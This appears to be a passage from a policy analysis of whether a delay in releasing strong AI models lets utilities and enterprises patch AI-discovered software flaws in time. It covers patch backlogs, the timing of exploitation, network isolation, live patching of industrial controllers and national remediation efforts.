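The share of systems that are never patched has little effect on how many are patched during a delay of six or nine weeks. A larger never-patched share slightly raises that number, because the other systems have to be patched faster to keep the median at 87 days. The effect is much larger when the target is high. If 9% of systems are never patched, patching 90% of all systems takes about 16 months instead of nine and a half. If 25% are never patched, no delay would be long enough to reach 90%.

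Neither percentage is well established. In the four Qualys cohorts, between 5.1% and 18% of instances were still unpatched after a year, though organisations may have patched some of them since. Tenable found in older data that more than a quarter of organisations' flaws were never fixed. In Microsoft's study, about half the units of three device models still ran old firmware after roughly a decade, so the unpatched share could be even higher for industrial controllers.

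### When new flaws keep arriving

The calculation so far covers a single set of flaws, but each stronger model may find flaws that earlier ones missed. AISI's estimate implied that the ability to attack was doubling every 4.7 months. Operators would then face a continuing stream of patches, which they may not be able to install as fast as new ones arrive.

Suppose a utility has a backlog of *B* = 600 patches and its staff can install *m* = 100 a month. If the number of new patches each month is *a*, the backlog after *t* months is *B* + (*a* − *m*)*t*. It reaches zero after *B*/(*m* − *a*) months, but only if *m* is larger than *a*.

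| New patches per month | Backlog after 3 months | Backlog after 6 months | Time to clear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 0 | 6 months |
| 50 | 450 | 300 | 1 year |
| 90 | 570 | 540 | 5 years |
| 100 | 600 | 600 | Never |
| 120 | 660 | 720 | Never |

A one-time delay can clear the backlog only if the utility installs patches faster than new ones arrive and the delay is long enough. If 90 new patches arrive each month, staff can install only ten more from the backlog, so a three-month delay reduces it by 5%. If 120 arrive each month, the backlog grows during the delay.

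Restricted release can increase the number of new patches during the delay. When it does, an operator that was barely keeping up will fall behind.

How long the AI-driven surge of patches lasts depends on whether software runs out of flaws. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) distinguishes two cases. If nobody adds new flaws, the surge ends once AI has found the existing ones. If developers keep adding flaws through new code, updates and configuration changes, patches keep arriving. A delay helps much more in the first case, because operators can finish working through the surge.

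Real software changes constantly, so the second case is more realistic. Even in a program that never changed, new flaws could turn up for years. Lohn and Jackson modelled the number of flaws found each week as *Ct*<sup>−α</sup>, where *t* is the number of weeks of searching, *C* is the initial weekly rate and α determines how quickly that rate falls.

For simple automated testing, which feeds a program randomly altered inputs, α was between 2 and 4, and discoveries practically stopped after a few months. For people competing for rewards, α was about 0.4 and *C* about 6, so they would still find a flaw every two weeks after ten years. Lohn and Jackson also considered a hypothetical AI with an α of 0.04, which by the same formula would still find more than four flaws a week after ten years.

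Lohn and Jackson note that software has a finite supply of flaws, so the real rate of discovery must eventually fall. But if stronger models search more creatively as well as faster, the supply could last far longer than any delay a developer has accepted.

Some evidence suggests that software makers are already falling behind. *Rethinking Vulnerability Remediation as a Capacity Allocation Problem* (Stucke, 2026) examined 2,000 issues from Apache, a foundation that oversees many open-source projects, and 2,000 from the core of Mozilla's software. About 94% of the Apache issues and nearly all of the Mozilla ones joined queues where work arrived at least as fast as people finished it. Issues in those queues took about three times as long to resolve as issues in shrinking queues.

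The study covered issues of all kinds at software projects, so it doesn't measure how well utilities keep up with patches. Slow queues at software makers still matter for step 3, because operators can't install a fix before it is finished. Anthropic's disclosure figures also suggest slow queues, with between six and seven new reports for every patch.

The patching load is also growing. Atkinson reports that FIRST, an association of incident response teams, now expects about 66,000 published vulnerabilities in 2026, or 181 a day, after the actual number ran 46% above its February forecast. The new forecast is 37% higher than the 48,172 vulnerabilities that Qualys counted for 2025. If patching work grew at the same rate, an operator that could have handled 20% more patches in 2025 would now be falling behind. Most operators can ignore most of these flaws, so their work may grow by less.

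An average can also hide surges. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) tracked more than 4,400 flaws in 260 open-source projects over seven years and found bursts of discoveries followed by delayed patching. The release of a much stronger model could cause such a burst, and a team that can handle the average load may still be months behind afterward.

Stucke estimated that handling the most severe flaws first, with no extra staff, would have shortened the time critical flaws stayed open by 227 days at Apache and 59 days at Mozilla. The estimate comes from replaying past records, so real teams might gain less. Reordering the work also doesn't reduce the total backlog, because less severe flaws wait longer.

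Slowing the discovery of flaws to avoid overloading the patching queue would be risky if attackers kept searching. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models a case in which defenders patch quickly enough but discover flaws too slowly to keep up with growing attacker activity. Defenders need to improve at both discovery and patching.

### Share patched and risk removed

Patching 76% of systems does not remove 76% of the risk, so this method can overestimate or underestimate how much risk patching removes.

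An attacker may need only one vulnerable machine. Suppose a hospital has 20 machines that outsiders can reach, and each has a 95% chance of being patched when the delay ends. If those chances are independent, the probability that all 20 are patched is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 36%. Raising it to 90% would require a 99.5% chance for each machine. The target in step 1 should therefore be much higher where a single weak machine gives access to the rest.

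Faghani's simulations of attacks spreading through networks show a similar effect. In networks already divided into better-separated parts, doubling the capacity to fix flaws reduced the backlog by 61% but the risk by only 25%. The networks and parameters were invented, so the exact numbers don't apply to a real utility.

An unpatched system is in danger only if somebody has an exploit for it, so Lohn and Jackson multiplied the share of unpatched systems by the share of flaws with an exploit. For flaws that became public before a patch existed, this product peaked at 41% on day 55 and fell to 8.5% after a year. By their formulas, about 78% of systems are still unpatched on day 55, and about half of the flaws have an exploit.

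That discount was reasonable in 2022. If AI can turn a published fix into an exploit within a day, it is safer to assume that every flaw has an exploit, so the exploitable share equals the unpatched share.

The share of systems patched can also understate the benefit of a delay, because it doesn't reflect how soon operators will patch the rest. Qualys suggests counting exposure-days instead, the sum of the days each system stays vulnerable. The two measures differ substantially for plants with yearly patching windows and a patch ready on day 0.

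| Plants, patch ready on day 0 | 42 days | 63 days | 180 days | 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share patched when the delay ends | 12% | 17% | 49% | 100% |
| Reduction in exposure-days after release | 22% | 32% | 74% | 100% |

After a 180-day delay, half of the plants are still unpatched, but each of those has an outage within the next 185 days. Without the delay, some would have been exposed for a full year. Both rows are relevant when judging a delay for industrial plants.

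For enterprises whose patching follows the basic exponential curve, the two measures give the same percentages. If some systems are never patched, exposure-days have no upper limit, so the calculation needs a cut-off date.

Systems and flaws also differ in importance. Operators usually patch office computers first, so the systems still unpatched may include the more valuable servers. The best approach is to run the calculation separately for each kind of system and leave out flaws of little use to an attacker.

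### If operators patch faster

The other objection is that all these patching times come from ordinary years, and operators might work faster if they knew that a dangerous model was coming in two months.

Installation should then be faster. Halving the median patching time from 87 days to 43.5 would raise the share patched after 42 days from 28% to 49%, and after 63 days from 39% to 63%. Lohn and Jackson considered patching five times as fast, which would raise these shares to 81% and 92%. At plants, faster work matters less than more frequent planned outages. With two outages a year, plants could patch 23% in 42 days, 35% in 63 and nearly all in 180.

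Past responses to danger only modestly support this hope. In the Moody's data, organisations patched exploited flaws 20 days faster than other flaws, at the median. That may be partly because the exploited flaws affected different products. Tenable found that whether an exploit existed made little difference to how many flaws stayed open.

Stucke's results suggest that urgency has more effect where an organisation has formal procedures for acting on it. The study tested how well an issue's severity label predicted whether people would fix it quickly, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.505 at Apache, 0.643 at Mozilla and 0.785 for security updates at the software company Red Hat. The three organisations differ in many other ways, so the procedures may not be the cause.

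Faster installation doesn't help if the patch arrives after the delay ends. If a patch is released on day 76, the share protected by day 63 is zero, however quickly operators work. If it were released on day 14 instead, enterprises working at their usual speed could protect 32% by day 63. Releasing the patch sooner may be easier than installing it faster in cases like the substation library, where nearly all of the 76 days were spent waiting for a release.

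Changing procedures also takes time. The 180 days before CISA's new deadlines for federal agencies take effect are nearly three times as long as the public wait between Mythos Preview and Fable 5. An operator that starts reorganising when a developer announces a delay may be ready only for the model after the delayed one.

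## Protecting systems before they can be patched

An operator that can't patch in time can still make a flaw harder to reach. Disconnecting a controller from the internet or blocking a supplier's remote login needs no new firmware and usually no shutdown, so an operator can often do either during a delay far too short for patching.

Disconnecting a system also protects it against flaws that nobody has found yet. An outsider who can't connect to a pump controller can't attack it over the internet, even with a flaw that an AI model discovers next month. By contrast, nobody can write a network filter for a particular attack until somebody has described it. Many of the flaws that matter during a deployment delay are still unknown, so operators gain most from measures that don't depend on knowing them.

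### What an operator can finish

| Measure | Likely time | Protects against unknown flaws? | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking devices off the internet | Up to six weeks | Yes | Attackers already inside the office network |
| Closing remote access, replacing weak passwords | Up to six weeks | Yes, where access is closed | Stolen logins for the access that remains |
| Filtering known attacks | Up to three months to set up, then days per flaw | Rarely | New or altered attacks |
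| Separating plant and office networks | Three months for one site, a year or more for many | Yes | Attacks over the permitted connections |
| Patching without a restart | Under a second in a laboratory | No | Every other flaw |
| Replacing equipment | Years | Only if the new design is better | Flaws in the new equipment |

Apart from the laboratory result, these times are rough estimates from the work involved, because good measurements are scarce.

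In six weeks, an operator can usually look for exposed devices and disconnect those that don't need a connection. In the July 2026 attacks on American water systems, the most common way in was through a cellular modem. A technician can remove one in a single visit, though finding them all may take longer. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published an eight-point plan against automated attacks, which Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* summarises. The plan starts with keeping an inventory and regularly checking which systems outsiders can reach. The next step is to restrict as many of those systems as possible to staff and partners, then harden the rest.

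Some connections have to stay. A water company that reads tank levels over the modem must either send someone to the site or put the connection behind a gateway that checks who is logging in. The gateway then becomes a target that needs its own patches, and if nobody updates it, it gives the old controller behind it limited protection. According to Microsoft data cited in Cybernews' *Attackers exploit just 0.5% of disclosed vulnerabilities*, network appliances can go unpatched for more than a year, compared with a median of about two weeks for Windows workstations.

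ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* cites the NCSC's annual report, which found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began with attacks on public-facing applications, attacks on remote services, phishing or misuse of valid accounts. Taking systems off the internet directly reduces the first two, but does much less about an employee who gives away a password. ITPro doesn't say how the 88% divides among the four, so the figure gives only a rough idea of how much this work could prevent.

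In three months, an operator can install filters and perhaps separate the plant network at one site. Separation takes longer than disconnection because engineers first have to list every connection the plant needs, such as production reports and supplier support. If they miss one, they may cut off something the process depends on. A company with dozens of sites and suppliers could easily need a year, and some changes may have to wait for an outage.

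Equipment replacement is too slow to make much difference on this scale.

### Workarounds for flaws that attackers already use

When a flaw is known but a plant can't install the patch, engineers need precise instructions for blocking the attack. The manufacturer's advisory usually doesn't include them. Huff and colleagues sorted the 1,391 entries on CISA's KEV list by the help available.

| What the maker offered besides a patch | Share of KEVs |
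|---|---|
| No advisory at all | 11.3% |
| An advisory without a workaround or mitigation | 70.4% |
| Only generic advice | 5.0% |
| Specific steps | 13.4% |

Specific protective steps were available for about 186 flaws. Even these are hard to use at scale because only 12.4% of advisories were in the modern machine-readable format that lets software match them to a plant's equipment, so an engineer has to find and read the rest.

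The researchers then tried to fill the gap. For a set of flaws relevant to industrial sites, they matched each description to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques and defences, and turned the suggested defences into steps that a plant could follow. This produced 252 workarounds and mitigations for 198 flaws. Dividing the network into separate parts was by far the most common, and the researchers expected over half of the defensive techniques to block the attack reliably. User training did worse, which is unsurprising because almost three quarters of the flaws relevant to industrial sites can be exploited without any action by a user.

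If none of the 198 flaws already had specific instructions, the new steps would raise the share with usable instructions from 13% to about 28%. However, the team rated the steps on paper and did not test them in plants, where a step that looks safe can still block a command that a process needs.

The study has other weaknesses. The introduction gives 1,364 entries instead of 1,391, though this hardly changes the percentages. An OpenAI language model assigned the product categories behind the estimate that 65.4% of entries could affect industrial sites. When a second analyst checked a tenth of the entries, agreement was lower on whether an alternative to patching existed, probably because advisories are hard to find on makers' websites. The 13% may therefore be somewhat too low, but the true figure would have to be much higher for an operator to count on finding instructions.

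### Patching a controller while it runs

A patch that needed no restart would remove the longest delay in industrial patching, waiting for an outage. Rajput and colleagues showed that such a patch is technically possible for one kind of flaw. Their tool, ICSPatch, repairs the control program (the instructions written for a particular plant) while the controller is running it.

It works in four steps:

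1. Engineers load a copy of the program onto a spare controller and find an input that makes it crash.
2. ICSPatch simulates the crash on an ordinary computer and traces it back to the faulty instruction.
3. It builds a tiny patch, usually a check that a value isn't too large for the memory set aside for it.
4. It writes the patch into unused memory on the working controller, then changes one instruction so that the program runs the new code.

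The researchers tested it on 24 deliberately flawed programs for five kinds of system, including a chemical plant and a smart grid. Installing a patch took between 223 and 332 milliseconds, and the critical change to the running program took less than half a microsecond. The patches slowed each cycle of the program by at most 17.4 microseconds. A typical cycle lasts from a few milliseconds to a few seconds, so the delay would be negligible for most processes.

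They also connected a real controller to a simulated desalination plant and attacked it. Without the patch, the controller's software crashed and the flow of fresh water fell sharply. With the patch, the flow stayed normal.

The fraction of a second doesn't include preparation. In the one case that the researchers broke down, copying and loading the controller's memory took about 13 minutes. Engineers must also find the crashing input beforehand and, because ICSPatch can't guarantee that the patch is correct, check it on the spare controller. For a reactor, this check could take far longer than everything else. ICSPatch also needs full administrator access to the controller, which many owners would be reluctant to grant over a network.

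ICSPatch's main limit is that it does not repair firmware, which is where Microsoft found the old flaws in plants. Two earlier research tools, HERA and RapidPatch, can change firmware without a restart, but HERA relies on features of particular processors and RapidPatch needs a patch from the developer of the device's operating system. Neither helps if the maker has stopped writing patches.

For now, operators that want to install fixes without interrupting service are more likely to get that ability from a supplier. According to Computer Weekly's *UK's NCSC warns of 'wave of patches'*, the NCSC recommends turning on suppliers' automatic "hot-patching" features, which do this, wherever they are available and secure. This advice is easier to follow for an office server than for a controller from 2009.

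### How soon attacks begin

The security company Rapid7 tracked 43 high- and critical-severity flaws that attackers newly exploited in the third quarter of 2026. On average, attacks began three days after disclosure, and 71% of the exploitation occurred within the first week (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). At the 87-day median from the Moody's data, enterprises would have patched only about 5% of their systems by then.

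Other analyses make attackers look much slower.

| Analysis | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid7, third quarter of 2026 | Disclosure to exploitation | Average of 3 days |
| Rapid7, 2025 | Publication to CISA's KEV listing | Median of 5 days, mean of 28.5 |
| VulnCheck, 2026 | Disclosure to exploitation | Median of 80 days, with 23.4% exploited within a day |

The 2025 figures come from Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure*, and Cybernews reported VulnCheck's. All of them have fallen. VulnCheck's median was previously 120 days, and Rapid7's median time to a KEV listing was 8.5 days a year earlier.

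Much of the disagreement probably comes from the age of the flaws in each sample. Suppose attackers start using ten flaws during one quarter. Five became public that quarter, and attacks on them began 0, 1, 3, 5 and 20 days after disclosure. The other five are older, and attacks on them began 120, 200, 300, 500 and 900 days after disclosure. A study of only the new flaws would find a median delay of 3 days, with 80% exploited within a week, while a study of all ten would find a median of 70 days, with 40% exploited within a week. Both results are accurate, but a study limited to flaws disclosed in the same quarter can't detect a delay longer than about three months.

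Mixing means and medians adds to the confusion. Rapid7's 2025 mean was almost six times its median, which suggests that a minority of flaws took many months to reach CISA's list. The three-day average may also be a median. If it is a mean over the same flaws as the 71%, the slower 29% contribute at least two of its three days, so attacks on the rest must have started within about a day on average.

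The dates on CISA's list show when CISA added each flaw, which can be long after the attacks began. Attackers may have only recently started exploiting the 2015 flaw that CISA listed in August 2026, or they may have been using it quietly for years.

Few organisations can patch within three days, so protection against the fastest attacks has to be in place before the flaw becomes public. Patching during a delay helps against slower attacks. If half of exploited flaws aren't attacked until at least 80 days after disclosure, an operator that uses three months to install overdue patches can still fix many flaws before they are attacked.

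### Which flaws to close first

In November 2026, Microsoft found that only about 2,000 of the nearly 383,000 flaws disclosed since 1999, or roughly 0.5%, had been used in a known attack. Cybernews gives the shares by type, so we can estimate how often attackers have used each type of flaw.

| Type of flaw | Share of all flaws | Share of exploited flaws | Chance of known exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
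| Running an attacker's code on a user's computer or application | 4% | 13% | 1.7% |
| Running an attacker's code on a server | 20% | 37% | 1.0% |
| Gaining higher privileges on a machine | 11% | 18% | 0.9% |
| Crashing or blocking a system | 16% | 7% | 0.2% |
| Planting malicious code in a web page | 15% | 4% | 0.1% |

Attackers prefer flaws that give them control, but a flaw's type alone is a weak guide to whether it will be attacked. Even in the top row, more than 98% of flaws have no known attack. An operator also has to check whether outsiders can reach the machine and whether the attack needs a password or a click. Of the 43 exploited flaws in Rapid7's data, 34 needed neither a password nor a click.

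A sensible order for most operators therefore starts with machines that outsiders can reach and that have a flaw attackers already use. Reachable machines with a flaw that gives control without a login come next, even if nobody has reported an attack. The NCSC likewise advises working inwards from the edge of the network, then moving to critical security systems if capacity allows. Flaws on isolated machines can usually wait for the next maintenance window.

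Industrial operators should depart from this order for flaws that crash a program, and rank them by what the crash would do to the plant's process. Crashes look unimportant in Microsoft's figures because a thief gains little from crashing an office program, but a hostile state may want to crash a program that controls a pump, as the desalination experiment illustrates.

Sorting fixes has become more important because their number has grown so fast. Microsoft fixed 1,413 flaws in its October 2026 update, compared with 180 in October 2025 and 1,273 in all of 2025, according to Cybernews' *Microsoft fixes 1,400+ vulnerabilities in October, exceeding 2025’s annual total* (2026). Help Net Security's *Microsoft fixes exploited Mark of the Web bypass vulnerability (CVE-2026-96951)* (2026) reported that attackers were already using one of the October flaws. They were using two of the 974 flaws fixed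 in September, according to CyberScoop.

These figures show that the large number of flaws discovered hasn't led to a similarly large number of attacks on them before they are fixed. They don't show how many of the 1,413 flaws attackers will use later. Help Net Security also reported that 55 of the October flaws were "wormable", meaning that an attack could spread from machine to machine without anyone clicking anything. The total matters less for an office computer, where a single update can contain hundreds of fixes, than for a plant, where engineers have to decide whether any of the fixes justifies stopping the process.

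### Is AI already increasing attacks?

Christiaan Beek of Rapid7 said in October that company boards often confuse AI-driven discovery, which has surged, with exploitation, "which hasn't materialized". He said only 8% of the threat reports Rapid7 tracked described AI as an operational part of an attack, Pogorelec reported. A month later, the NCSC said it had seen a significant increase in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*.

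Beek and the NCSC can both be right, because they describe different attacks. Beek meant attacks that exploit software flaws. The NCSC described free programs such as ARTEX and Cairn, which use AI agents to probe a network automatically and were originally meant for authorised security tests. Attackers who use them mostly exploit default or leaked passwords, badly protected connections between programs, and configuration mistakes. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC said these attacks exploit neither new vulnerabilities nor known, unpatched ones. A company could therefore install every available patch and still be vulnerable to them.

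The periods differ too, since Rapid7's figures end in September, roughly when the NCSC's increase begins. The NCSC's totals for the time before that give Beek some support. In the year to August 2026, it helped with 337 incidents, 80 of them nationally significant. The year before, it handled 429, 204 of them nationally significant, according to Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week*. If the NCSC counted both years in the same way, nationally significant incidents fell by about 60% over a period when several much stronger models came out.

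Neither side has a good measure of how much AI contributes. The 8% is a share of reports, not of attacks, and investigators often can't tell whether a person or a model wrote an exploit. The NCSC reported breaches and disrupted services, but the press accounts don't include a figure for the increase. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the intelligence firm Infrawatch found 8,105 machines running such attack programs, though some of the machines may belong to legitimate testers.

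The evidence so far suggests that AI has made simple attacks faster and cheaper but has not caused a large rise in the exploitation of software flaws. But Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, sees a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC also thinks attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in old infrastructure equipment on a large scale by 2028. If so, owners of old controllers have about two years to prepare, enough for one or two annual outages.

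A deployment delay would do little about the attacks the NCSC described, because the attackers often use cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Strong passwords and fewer exposed services would help immediately.

### Efforts to speed up repair

Governments and companies are also trying to shorten the time between discovering a flaw and installing a patch, but each effort affects only part of that process.

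| Effort | Step it could shorten |
|---|---|
| Gold Eagle, the US clearinghouse | Sorting reports and choosing what to fix first |
| AI-written patches | Writing the fix |
| Microsoft's "risk cohorts" | Deciding which updates to install first |
| The NCSC's "patch wave" advice | Installation |

In May 2026, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, warned organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI uncovers flaws that have built up over decades, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. He advised them to update more often, automate where possible, and replace old systems that can't be brought back into support.

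Microsoft's October total shows that the forecast was right about the number of fixes. It is less clear whether the advice has made anyone install them faster. Organisations that switched to automatic updates in May could have benefited within weeks, but a plant with a yearly outage may not have been able to act on the warning yet. The UK has since announced £70 million for a centre to identify vulnerabilities across critical infrastructure and the wider economy, according to ITPro. The centre could help operators find exposed equipment sooner, which matters for the six-week measures.

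Gold Eagle originated in an executive order of 2 June 2026, which called for a clearinghouse run in voluntary cooperation with the AI industry (Mayer Brown, 2026). At the launch in July, the White House (2026) promised to receive and patch flaws "at a speed and scale never seen before". It also said the clearinghouse had begun taking in information and setting priorities, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*.

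The system the government has built is more modest. Gold Eagle works inside VINCE, the platform CISA already used for vulnerability reports, according to GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*. The software announced in August helps staff screen and organise incoming reports (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). It is also supposed to identify findings that need immediate action, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*.

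Better sorting of reports would help, because maintainers waste time on false or exaggerated ones. But the launch claims don't show that Gold Eagle has sped up any patch. To judge that, we would need to compare the time from report to fix before and after July. Even with a very good clearinghouse, volunteer maintainers would still have to write the fixes, and utilities would still have to install them.

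AI-written patches address the shortage of people to write fixes. The most encouraging result so far is that Anthropic's customers made 2,100 fixes in three weeks, but that figure comes from Anthropic, which sells the model, and doesn't show how many of the fixes later failed.

Failed fixes matter because attackers study patches. A Tenable researcher told Help Net Security that one of the Windows flaws attackers exploited in 2026 existed because Microsoft's patch for an earlier exploited flaw was incomplete. Nothing suggests that AI wrote that patch, but the case shows that a fix needs careful checking whoever writes it, and an AI system that drafts patches faster gives people more to check.

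Writing the fix faster would also have saved at most a day for the substation library, because nearly all the delay came afterward. An AI system would help more if it ran the release tests, or adapted the fix to the older versions that equipment makers still use, as Debian did for the imaging library. A plant would still have to wait for an outage to update its controllers, so its engineers should disconnect or isolate them in the meantime.
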